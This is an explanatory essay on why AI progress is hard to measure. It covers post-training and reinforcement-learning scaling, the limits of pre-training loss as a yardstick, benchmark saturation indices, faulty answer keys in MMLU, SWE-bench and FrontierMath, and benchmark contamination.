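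Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that cost limited many uses of AI more than capability did. They give the example of GPT-4o, which cost a quarter as much as GPT-4 and was about as capable or better. A developer who wanted to call a model hundreds of times for one task would notice that price cut at once, but a blind comparison would not show it.

Many users' tasks were already easy for the older model. In Interconnects' *Scaling realities*, written before GPT-4.5, Nathan Lambert argued that scaling was still working in the technical sense while improvement for the average user was slowing. GPT-3.5 had made chatbots compelling but unreliable, and GPT-4 had made ordinary conversation, coding and mathematics workable, so it was hard to say what a better chatbot would look like. He added that people assume a model that sounds intelligent can do many things, so later models become reliable at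 things people thought they could already do. "Robustness is hard to get excited about," he wrote. Lambert offers no measurements of what average users experience, and his argument is about chat. People who give agents hours-long tasks may have seen improvement speed up over the same period.

Greater reliability is also hard to see from one person's experience. Suppose someone asks 20 questions a week, and a new model lowers the error rate from 5% to 2.5%. In a month of 80 questions, the old model makes four errors on average and the new one makes two. But the new model has about a one in four chance of making at least as many errors in its first month as the old one made in its last. This user might reasonably report that nothing had changed, even though halving the error rate is a large improvement.

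Users who ask about an unfamiliar subject often can't tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one, so a more accurate model looks the same to them as a less accurate one. In a blind comparison, they then vote based on what they can judge, such as length, tone or formatting. As models improve, fewer people can check their answers, so the better model's win rate can shrink towards 50% while accuracy keeps improving.

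Frequent releases also make progress harder to see. If each release wins 57% of comparisons with the previous version, it seems only slightly better, but after five releases the newest model should beat the original in 80% of comparisons. A user who moved straight from the first version to the last would notice a difference that someone who used every version might never have noticed. This probably affected how people saw GPT-4.5, because by then many were used to GPT-4o and no longer had the original GPT-4 in mind.

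Other users miss an improvement because they never try the better model. In August 2025, Altman published figures, quoted by Willison, on the share of ChatGPT users who used a reasoning model on a given day. After the release of GPT-5, that share rose from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Before the release, more than 90% of users in each group went a typical day without using the models that were strongest at mathematics and code.

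## Progress that does not come from lower pre-training loss

Much of reasoning models' strength in mathematics and code comes from what developers do after pre-training. There are four main ways to improve a model's performance at that stage.

| Method | What it changes | When someone pays for it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples | The parameters, so that answers resemble the examples | Once, before release |
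| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | The parameters, so that successful answers become more likely | Once, before release |
| Longer reasoning | How much the model writes before it answers | At every use |
| Tools | What the model can look up, calculate or run | At every use |

Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the result, as in mathematics and code. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), a model attempted each mathematics problem 16 times, and training then made the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts were right or all were wrong, the model learned nothing from that problem, because no attempt was better than another.

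Longer reasoning and tools don't change a model's parameters, so its loss on ordinary text stays the same. But a model that is bad at arithmetic can still factor 8,051 if it can write and run a short program.

### Why loss stops being a common yardstick

Suppose a certain question on the web is followed by the correct answer 40% of the time, a popular wrong answer 40% of the time and a joke 20% of the time. For simplicity, each answer is a single token. The next table compares a perfectly pre-trained model with the same model after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers (the figures are invented).

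| | Pre-trained | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 40% | 98% |
| Probability of the wrong answer | 40% | 1% |
| Probability of the joke | 20% | 1% |
| Loss on the web's answers (nats) | 1.05 | 2.77 |

The second model is much better at answering the question, even though it is much worse at predicting what people write. Cao and colleagues found that, in real models, training to follow instructions raised the loss on human text. So comparing the losses of a pre-trained and a post-trained model shows which one predicts human text better, but not which one is more useful.

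Developers can still compare models by their loss before post-training, but this comparison does not account for any later improvements. Two products built on the same pre-trained model have the same pre-training loss even if only one can solve olympiad problems.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue the roughly hundredfold growth in compute from one GPT generation to the next. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, but said it still outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, such as coding and search.

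Epoch AI's explanation is that post-training had become the cheaper way to improve a model. Developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Around September 2024, they found new ways to train models to reason. With these methods, tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. Epoch AI estimates that the methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, the cost of pre-training falls from $200 million to $20 million, while post-training still costs $2 million. The tenfold saving is a rough figure based on limited data, and it varies between benchmarks.

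OpenAI could have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't because post-training a larger model takes more experiments, time and good training tasks, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. Josh You of Epoch AI told the publication Transformer that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. He called this a big disaster from OpenAI's point of view.

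A smaller final training run doesn't mean GPT-5 was cheaper to develop. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, as Epoch AI notes in its review of 2025, and the company was projected to spend about $9 billion on research compute in 2025, up from about $5 billion. It is also unclear which compute to count toward a model. If a large model writes training data for a smaller one, some of the large model's compute should arguably be included in the smaller one's total.

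GPT-5 also improved on OpenAI's earlier reasoning models. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates from OpenAI's charts that o3, released a few months earlier, needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5's scores on SWE-bench and GPQA.

GPT-5's reception was cooler than its scores, partly because some users missed the older models. Many people had also been waiting for a model called GPT-5 since late 2023 and probably expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. As Transformer describes, the news that GPT-5 had used less compute than its predecessor seemed to confirm headlines that scaling was dead. But it shows only that OpenAI had found a way to improve its models with less compute at the time. It is little evidence of what a larger pre-training run followed by the same post-training would have achieved.

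Forecasts that extrapolate from spending alone miss this kind of gain. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, projected how often AI-written programs would pass their tests as developers spent more on computing:

| Computing budget | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| $10 million | about 65% |
| $100 million | about 75% |
| $1 billion | about 80% |
| $1 trillion | 90% |

The last thousandfold increase in spending adds as many percentage points as the first tenfold increase. By the time CSET published these figures, record pass rates were already higher, because people had found better ways to use existing models. The projection may have been right about the effect of spending more with a fixed method, but it failed to predict what AI would be able to do.

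### How reinforcement learning and longer reasoning scale

When OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it published two charts of accuracy on AIME, the mathematics competition. One plotted accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other against inference compute, which is the compute a model uses to produce an answer. Both horizontal axes were logarithmic, and on both charts the points lay close to a straight line. Ord compared the slopes:

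| Increase in compute | Accuracy on AIME |
|---|---|
| 100 times the inference compute | from about 20% to 80% |
| 100 times the reinforcement learning | from about 33% to 66% |
| 10,000 times the reinforcement learning (o1 and o3 together) | from about 26% to 88% |

The last row comes from a later OpenAI chart that used another version of the test. By these figures, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the score only about as much as letting the model write three times as many tokens.

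Reinforcement learning also makes longer reasoning possible, and Ord thinks most of its benefit comes from this. He compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with Sonnet 3.6, from which it was probably derived. At the same answer length, the newer model was only slightly better. Most of the improvement came from reasoning about 30 times as long, which makes each answer cost about 30 times as much. The developer pays this extra cost every time a user asks a question, whereas it can spread the cost of training over all its users.

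Ord then estimates what it would take to match a full GPT generation through reinforcement learning alone:

1. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times the pre-training compute of the last.
2. Two earlier estimates suggest that 100 times the training compute is worth about 1,000 times the inference compute.
3. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference does for the same gain.
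4. So a generation's worth of improvement takes about 1,000,000 times the reinforcement learning.

The early increases in reinforcement learning added little to total training compute because reinforcement learning started as a tiny share of it. If it went from 1% to 10% of pre-training compute between o1 and o3, the total rose by only about 9%. But a chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company was using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies total training compute by 5.5, and each one after that multiplies it by nearly ten. Ord expected one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before gains of this kind, which need little extra compute, ran out.

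The arithmetic about costs is hard to dispute, but the factor of a million is less certain. One of the two estimates in the second step comes from board games, and both predate reasoning models. Small errors also compound, because the third step's ratio multiplies the number of tenfold increases in the second. If 100 times the training compute were worth 300 times the inference compute instead of 1,000, and the ratio were 1.5 instead of 2, the factor would be about 5,000.

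On Ord's figures, tripling reinforcement learning helps about as much as increasing pre-training 1.4 times, whereas Epoch AI estimated that tripling post-training helps at least as much as tripling pre-training. Some of the disagreement may come from how they attribute gains, since Ord separates the gain from longer answers and Epoch AI may have counted it as a gain from training.

In a reply to Ord, one reader also objected that reinforcement learning may raise the level at which further thinking stops helping, so that no amount of thinking would let a model trained without it catch up. Ord agreed that reinforcement learning enables longer reasoning but answered that users still have to pay for that reasoning. Another reader expected people to pay much more once models could finish longer and more valuable tasks. Ord found this plausible for some industries but not for consumers.

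The slope may also be partly due to answers getting longer during training. If their length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, 100 times the compute allows only ten times the steps, which would halve the slope on a logarithmic axis. A developer could avoid some of this effect by limiting answer length.

Khatri and colleagues studied the shape of the curve directly, in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). They found that the share of problems a model solves, R, follows a sigmoid in the compute C spent on reinforcement learning:

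R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the share of problems solved at the start, A is the ceiling on that share, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model has R₀ = 20%, A = 60%, C_mid = 10,000 GPU-hours and B = 1. It solves 24% of the problems after 1,000 GPU-hours, 40% after 10,000, 56% after 100,000 and 60% after a million. The first two tenfold increases add 16 points each, so anyone who saw only those would draw a straight line and miss the ceiling.

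In the largest run, the curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training an 8-billion-parameter model closely predicted the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours. The ceiling was 61% on held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems.

This ceiling applies only to one combination of model, data and method. With an earlier version of the method, doing the model's final calculations at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer answers also raised it, though progress was slower at first. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning. The slope that Ord measured on OpenAI's charts is therefore not fixed, but these experiments don't show that better methods can keep raising the ceiling as fast as costs rise.

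It can also be hard to tell whether a run is nearing its ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted a sigmoid and a straight line against the logarithm of compute to two runs, and the two fits were often almost indistinguishable. When training continued until the compute had nearly doubled, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. Predictions held up well for mathematics but were much less reliable for coding and planning.

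### What pre-training still contributes

Reinforcement learning can reward a good answer only if the model produces one. If a model solves a problem in 10% of attempts, a batch of 16 attempts contains both successes and failures 81% of the time. At one success in 1,000 attempts, this falls to 1.6%, and at one in a million, the first success takes more than 60,000 batches on average. Pre-training largely determines the model's success rate at the start of reinforcement learning.

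Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Coverage Principle*, turn this into a measure. They define the coverage profile as

Cov_N = the probability that π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N

where x is a prompt, y is a response drawn from the distribution of the training data, π(y|x) is its probability in that distribution and π̂(y|x) is the probability the model gives it. Cov_N is thus the share of responses that the model makes at least N times too unlikely, and lower is better. If the data contain good answers to a task often enough, a low Cov_N means that someone who samples on the order of N answers will probably find a good one.

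Loss depends on the average of the logarithm of this ratio, while coverage depends on how often the ratio is very large. The two can therefore rank models differently. Suppose there are ten questions, each with a single good answer that the data always give, and compare two invented models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the good answer | 1/50 on all ten questions | 1/2 on nine, one in a million on the tenth |
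| Average loss per answer (nats) | 3.91 | 2.01 |
| Questions solved at the first attempt | 2% | 45% |
| Questions solved within 200 attempts | 98% | 90% |
| Cov_200 | 0% | 10% |

Model B has about half the loss of model A and is far better at the first attempt. But with enough sampling, reinforcement learning could find a good answer to every question with model A, while with model B it would almost certainly never find one for the tenth question.

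Chen and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they trained models on graph problems whose true probabilities they knew. The models' divergence from the data kept falling during training, but coverage sometimes got worse. When they allowed many attempts per problem, coverage predicted success better than divergence did. The divergence for a whole answer grew in proportion to the answer's length, while coverage at the end of training did not depend on length.

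The paper's main theorem shows that training a model to predict text tends to produce good coverage, and can do so even when the loss is very high. If a model assigns zero probability to a single rare answer, its average loss is infinite, but its coverage hardly changes. Nobody can calculate coverage for ordinary text, because the true probabilities are unknown, so developers can only approximate it by sampling many answers to problems they can check.

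In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) trained three small language models on artificial tasks that combine simple operations. Some versions could perform each operation reliably but still failed to improve under reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution. After a modest amount of training on worked examples of combined operations, reinforcement learning brought substantial gains.

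Reinforcement learning can also narrow the range of solutions a model can find. Cheng and colleagues compared models before and after training on mathematics problems. Most often, and especially in mathematics, the trained models solved more problems at the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts. They also used fewer different strategies per question (in one comparison, an average of 2.66 instead of 3.24). On a planning task that the original model almost never solved, training instead raised success both at the first attempt, from 3.8% to 9.9%, and within 1,024 attempts, from 34% to 51%.

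Pre-training loss can still be a useful guide. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human chess games, then used reinforcement learning to teach them chess puzzles. Pre-training loss predicted well how many puzzles a model would solve at the first attempt after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Models pre-trained on more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern.

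These results conflict less than they appear to. Shen and colleagues predicted success at the first attempt, and they compared models of one design trained on one kind of data, the conditions in which loss is the best guide. When they allowed 16 attempts, reinforcement learning hardly helped the larger models, and more pre-training was often the better use of compute. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning did increase the use of correct moves that had been almost absent before, but it also reinforced some wrong ones.

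The best split between pre-training and reinforcement learning also changed with the compute budget. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. With a small budget, reinforcement learning did little for a model that was still weak after pre-training. With a larger budget, further pre-training had diminishing returns. No one outside the companies that train frontier language models knows whether those models have a similar turning point, or where it is.

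### What developers say about larger pre-training runs

Doubts about larger training runs became public in late 2024. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* collected reports from unnamed employees at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that new models were falling short of expectations. OpenAI's next model, Orion, which became GPT-4.5, had reportedly matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through training, but its final improvement over GPT-4 was much smaller than GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, who had an obvious interest in denying a slowdown, disputed the reports. Sam Altman replied that "there is no wall", and Dario Amodei said he saw no evidence of levelling off.

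GPT-4.5 disappointed people but may still have improved as much as its pre-training compute predicted. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow estimated how benchmark scores rise with pre-training compute, using eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months. GPT-4.5 was on or above the extrapolated trend. The essay concludes that pre-training still worked but that developers could get the same improvement for far less money by other methods. An extrapolation from one company's models to another's is rough, but this one fits Epoch AI's account of GPT-5.

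Epoch AI expected the shift towards post-training to be temporary. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. Post-training compute, by one estimate, could grow tenfold every four months. At that pace, it would soon take up most of the budget, and further growth would require larger budgets. Epoch AI therefore predicted in 2025 that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5, unless good data or training tasks ran short. In 2026 it still estimated that compute for frontier models was growing fivefold a year. That growth shows that companies were willing to pay for larger runs, but it does not measure how much capability improved as a result.

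The most specific company claims from 2026 are Meta's. In *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta reports that it rebuilt its pre-training methods and can now reach the same capabilities with less than a tenth of the compute that its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, needed. Meta got this figure by fitting a scaling law to a series of small models, and Fortune (2026) reported it as a company claim. If the figure is right, better methods have made each unit of pre-training compute more productive, but it doesn't show whether ten times the compute still brings a worthwhile gain.

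Meta also says that it is developing larger models and that its results show its methods "scaling effectively". It reports that during reinforcement learning, success on the training tasks rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, both on the first attempt and within 16 attempts, and that accuracy on unseen tasks also rose smoothly. The gain within 16 attempts contrasts with the nearly flat results for the larger chess models. It suggests that reinforcement learning need not narrow the range of a model's answers, although 16 attempts is far fewer than the 1,024 at which Cheng and colleagues found most of the losses.

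## What benchmark saturation is and why scores flatten

Developers support claims like Meta's mostly with scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks marked in a fixed way. When the best scores on a benchmark stop rising, the models may have stopped improving at the skill it covers, or they may have kept improving in ways the benchmark can't measure.

### Saturation, stagnation and human level

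Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated if it meets two conditions:

1. The best models' scores are so close together that chance could explain the differences.
2. Those scores are near the highest that any model can attain on the benchmark.

If only the first condition holds, they call the benchmark stagnated. Suppose the five best models all score about 79% on a test where 100% is attainable. The models may share a weakness, the test may be too small to separate them, or it may measure something other than the intended skill. A stagnated benchmark can become informative again if developers find a better way to train models.

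Reaching human level on a benchmark is different from saturation or stagnation. If people average 70% on a large test and the five best models score between 75% and 90%, all five beat the human average, but the test still separates them clearly. Akhtar and colleagues also avoid human scores because these are often missing or inconsistently measured.

A benchmark can saturate without being flawed. If it is a sound test of a skill and all the best models get nearly everything right, they have probably mastered that skill.

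### The saturation index

To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues start from the scores of the five best models. With s₁ for the top score, s₅ for the fifth and n for the number of questions, they calculate:

1. The standard error of each score, which is its typical chance variation: SE(s) = √(s(1 − s)/n^α)
2. The standard error of the difference between the two scores: SE_Δ = √(SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)²)
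3. The range of scores relative to that error: R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE_Δ
4. The index: S = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the five scores are identical and falls towards 0 as they spread out. Akhtar and colleagues call values below 0.01 very low, up to 0.3 low, up to 0.7 moderate, up to 0.9 high, and anything above that very high.

The exponent α determines how much the measured uncertainty shrinks as the number of questions grows. The standard formula for independent questions has α = 1. Akhtar and colleagues chose 0.5 because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with α = 1 the largest would have hardly any measured uncertainty. The next table shows the calculation for an invented test of 1,000 questions with a top score of 92% and a fifth-highest score of 89%.

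| | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of questions | 32 | 1,000 |
| Standard error of the top score | 4.8 points | 0.9 points |
| Standard error of the fifth score | 5.6 points | 1.0 points |
| Standard error of the difference | 7.4 points | 1.3 points |
| R | 0.41 | 2.29 |
| Index | 0.85 | 0.005 |
| Category | high | very low |

The same five scores therefore indicate high saturation or almost none, depending on α. By the usual statistical standard, a difference of more than 1.96 standard errors is unlikely to be due to chance, so with α = 1 the top model is clearly better than the fifth.

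When Akhtar and colleagues changed α from 0.5 to 1 on their own data, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) kept the same category. They report that most category changes in their tests were to a neighbouring category, although the invented test moves by three categories. The index is therefore reasonable for comparing benchmarks, but it isn't enough to decide whether a particular benchmark is saturated.

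Setting α to 1 would not solve the problem. By chance alone, the highest and lowest scores of five equally good models with independent errors would typically differ by about 1.6 standard errors, which gives an index of about 0.07, or "low".

A better method would compare the models question by question. Suppose that in the example the top model gets 40 questions right that the fifth gets wrong, and the fifth gets 10 right that the top model gets wrong. The standard error of the difference is then 0.7 points, and the three-point gap is more than four times as large. But this method requires each model's individual answers, which a leaderboard of total scores doesn't include.

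The index also ignores the second condition in the definition. Because reliable estimates of the highest attainable score are rare, Akhtar and colleagues use the top model's score in its place. Any benchmark with closely bunched scores therefore gets a high index, however low those scores are. They give five examples:

| Benchmark | Subject | Range of the five best scores | Standard error of the difference | Index |
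|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | Varied, with regularly updated questions | 1.1 points | 10.3 points | 0.99 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics | 1.0 points | 3.4 points | 0.92 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 3.9 points | 7.6 points | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 6.7 points | 8.6 points | 0.55 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard questions by experts | 11.4 points | 9.3 points | 0.22 |

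The five best models scored between 98.2% and 99.2% on MATH-500, so the benchmark meets both conditions. LiveBench has an even higher index, but the best models scored only about 79% on it, which Akhtar and colleagues themselves describe as stagnation.

### Which benchmarks saturate

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text benchmarks widely used by developers or researchers. They counted 29 as saturated, with an index of at least 0.7, including 14 above 0.9. The 29 include stagnated benchmarks such as LiveBench because of how the index works. The next table lists the properties the team compared.

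| Property | Finding | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 42.9% saturated among benchmarks up to two years old, 54.5% among those over five | The trend is not statistically significant |
| Hidden test data | No clear difference from public benchmarks | Only four of the 60 were private |
| Curation by experts | Less saturation at comparable ages | Benchmarks with different kinds of curation differ in age |
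| Several languages | Less saturation than English-only benchmarks | They were 16 months younger on average |
| Known quality problems | More saturation | They were almost 21 months older on average |
| Multiple choice or free answers | No clear difference | |

Benchmark age makes most of these comparisons hard to interpret. Developers have had longer to train and tune models against an old benchmark, and its questions have had longer to spread across the web. Older benchmarks are also more often in English and crowdsourced, and researchers have had more time to find errors in them. When Akhtar and colleagues took age into account, the advantage of multilingual benchmarks largely disappeared. The benefit of expert curation held up somewhat better, but they caution that age may explain part of it.

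Besides age, the number of questions had the most consistent relationship with saturation. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because of how the index is calculated. With α = 0.5 and the same scores, a test with 16 times as many questions has half the standard error, and therefore a lower index.

### Little room at the top, and few useful questions

A score cannot exceed 100%, so even steady improvement looks smaller near the top. This flattening is the upper end of the S-shaped curve that relates scores to loss. The next table shows what happens when a model makes half as many errors as its predecessor. The last column shows how many questions it would take for the difference in scores to reach 1.96 standard errors, assuming the two models' errors are independent.

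| Error rate before and after | Rise in score | Questions needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 10% | 10 points | about 100 |
| 10% to 5% | 5 points | about 210 |
| 2% to 1% | 1 point | about 1,100 |
| 1% to 0.5% | 0.5 points | about 2,300 |

MATH-500 has only 500 questions. The top five models each made between four and nine mistakes, so a model that made half as many mistakes as the leader would get two more questions right.

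Many of a benchmark's questions may become too easy to separate the models long before the average score reaches 100%. *MMGist* (2026) reports results for 12 models from five companies on 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks of image understanding. The models' average accuracy was above 90% on 49.7% of the questions. Suppose every good model solves the same 950 of a test's 1,000 questions. If one model gets 30 of the other 50 right and another gets 40, their scores are 98% and 99%. The models differ only on those 50 questions, and the 950 they both solve bring their scores closer together.

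### Faulty questions and answer keys

The highest attainable score is often below 100% because the answer key is wrong for some questions and others have no right answer. *MMGist* cites a 2021 study by Northcutt and colleagues that found an average of 3.3% wrong labels across ten major benchmarks. Label errors at that rate matter little when the best model scores 60%, but at 96% they could account for most of the answers marked wrong.

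MMLU is the best-known case of a benchmark with faulty questions. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of its 57 subjects. They estimated that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors. Some have a wrong answer marked as correct, some have several right answers or none, and some lack the information needed to answer them. One econometrics question, for instance, refers to an equation that isn't there.

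A model that answered every sound question correctly and guessed among four options on the faulty ones would score about 95%. A model that scores well above this may have learned the wrong answers along with the right ones. Gema and colleagues suspected this in law and formal logic, where some models did at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones.

In virology, 57% of the questions checked were faulty. Llama 3.1 405B ranked 16th on all the virology questions, with 57%, but tied for first on the sound ones, with 93%. Only 43 sound questions remained, so a single answer is worth 2.3 points, and several of the ten models compared were only one or two answers apart. Removing the faulty questions raised the scores to a believable level but didn't reliably show which model was best.

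Software benchmarks have a similar problem, because the tests that check a model's code serve as the answer key. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model sees a description of the problem and the existing code, and its repair counts only if it passes every hidden test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the benchmark limited the gain, OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts.

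They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the hidden tests were too narrow and required details the description did not mention. One test required a particular function name, so a correct fix that used a different name failed. In 18.8%, the tests were too broad and checked for features nobody had asked for. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

About 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, are faulty. If nobody could solve them without inside knowledge and all the others were sound, the highest attainable score would be about 84%. A top score of 80.9% would then leave only about three points for improvement, rather than 19. By this estimate, scores flattened largely because the benchmark was saturated, not because models had stopped improving at software repair.

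When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three expert engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench to select the final 500. The later review covered only problems that a model often failed, so it could find tests that reject correct solutions but would mostly miss tests that accept incorrect ones.

Mathematics has fewer disputes about what counts as correct, but its benchmarks still contain many errors. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems, most of them unpublished, and its hardest part, Tier 4, is at the level of research. Epoch AI runs it with funding from OpenAI, which has exclusive access to some of the problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After a human review, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* put the share with errors at 42%:

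| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems before the review | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Problems left | 295 | 43 |
| Share with errors | 43% | 38% |

Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reproduces Epoch AI's announcement, reports that correcting FrontierMath raised scores across the board and left the ranking of models broadly similar. If every error in Tier 4 had caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a mathematician who solved every problem would have scored 62% on the old version. The best model in June 2026 scored 88% on the corrected version, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a marketing agency's blog post.

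The errors also change the meaning of an earlier forecast. For *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on the uncorrected problems 32 times. As the runs accumulated, the share of problems solved at least once grew more and more slowly and seemed to level off below 50%. All the models together had solved 57% at least once, and Epoch AI guessed that even unlimited runs would leave them below 70%.

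This plateau looked like a limit of the models, but only about 58% of the problems were free of errors, which is close to the score where the models levelled off. Errors in the benchmark therefore probably explain much of the plateau. The match doesn't prove that models had solved every sound problem, since a problem can contain an error and still have the right answer in its key.

The largest corrections come from physics. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts reviewed 152 apparent failures on three public benchmarks and attributed only four to the model. On two of the benchmarks, most of the errors came from programs that mark answers by fixed rules. On the third, which also uses a language model to mark answers, most came from the questions or answer keys. Removing flawed questions and correcting the marking raised scores by an average of 46 points, to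 between 85% and 95%. On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47% to 79%, and Claude Fable 5 from 47% to 76%.

Not every question that every model gets wrong is faulty, however. The study of image benchmarks found 695 questions that none of the 12 models solved, and reviewers confirmed defects in 27.8% of them. The remaining 500 or so may just be hard.

### Contamination and training for the test

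Contamination means that test questions, or close versions of them, are in a model's training data. It raises scores without an equal gain in skill, so a benchmark reaches its upper limit sooner. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four ways it happens:

- Developers collect web pages that include the benchmark's own files.
- They collect blog posts, teaching materials or worked solutions that discuss the questions.
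- They fine-tune on sets of questions and answers that resemble the benchmark.
- They add test questions deliberately to get a higher score.

Developers can search for exact copies and delete them, but this misses paraphrases and translations.

Contamination also makes models look more alike. Suppose two models can solve 60% and 80% of a test's questions without memorization, and both have memorized the answers to a random 30% of the questions. The weaker model scores 30% plus 60% of the remaining 70%, or 72%, and the stronger one scores 86%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 14.

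*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured the effect of benchmark contamination on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a public model with 7 billion parameters. One copy of the model was trained on 15,000 clean examples, another on about 14,000 examples that included six complete benchmarks three times each, and a third on 1.2 million clean examples.

| Training data | Average score on the six benchmarks | AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) |
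|---|---|---|
| 15,000 clean examples | 42.5% | 21.7% |
| About 14,000 examples, including the benchmarks | 53.3% | 40.0% |
| 1.2 million clean examples | 61.2% | 60.0% |

Training on the test questions raised the average score by 10.8 points, more than half the gain from training on 80 times as many clean examples. But the contaminated model still scored far below perfect, and on one benchmark it did no better than the first copy. A moderate score therefore doesn't prove that a model wasn't trained on the test questions.

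Keeping part of a test secret helps less than one might expect. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) studied training on questions that have the same content as test questions but different wording. This training raised scores on those test questions and on others from the same benchmark that had no such duplicates in the training data, but not on related benchmarks. The models had apparently learned something about that benchmark's style of question. This could help explain why Akhtar and colleagues found no clear benefit from hidden test data, although the four private benchmarks they studied are too few to show much.

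In its review of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI tested for contamination by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three recalled specific details of some problems or solutions. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the wording of one problem and its exact fix when given only the problem's ID. These examples show that the models had seen some of the material, but not how much this raised their scores.

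*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy questions are more likely to leak than hard ones, because specialists write the hard ones under controlled conditions and fewer copies circulate. The hard questions would then provide most of the valid information left in an old benchmark. This is plausible for examinations, but the hard problems in SWE-bench Verified come from public code too. When a model solves one that was judged almost impossible, the solution is better evidence of contamination than of skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and on one of them its written reasoning included a parameter that the hidden tests required but that was missing from the problem description.

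Faulty tests and leaked solutions can occur together, and they push scores in opposite directions. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. The best models' scores on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported the results of a second review. AI agents with human supervision found 27.4% of the problems broken, and software engineers found 34.1% broken. OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%.

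If all the broken problems were impossible, no model could have scored much above 70%, but some are too easy because their tests accept incomplete repairs. This was the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark according to the agents and 9.4% according to the engineers. Excluding these leaves about 23% to 25% of the benchmark with faults that work against the model. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, an essay on LessWrong, describes an independent review of the whole set that found 15% to 24% of the problems unsolvable.

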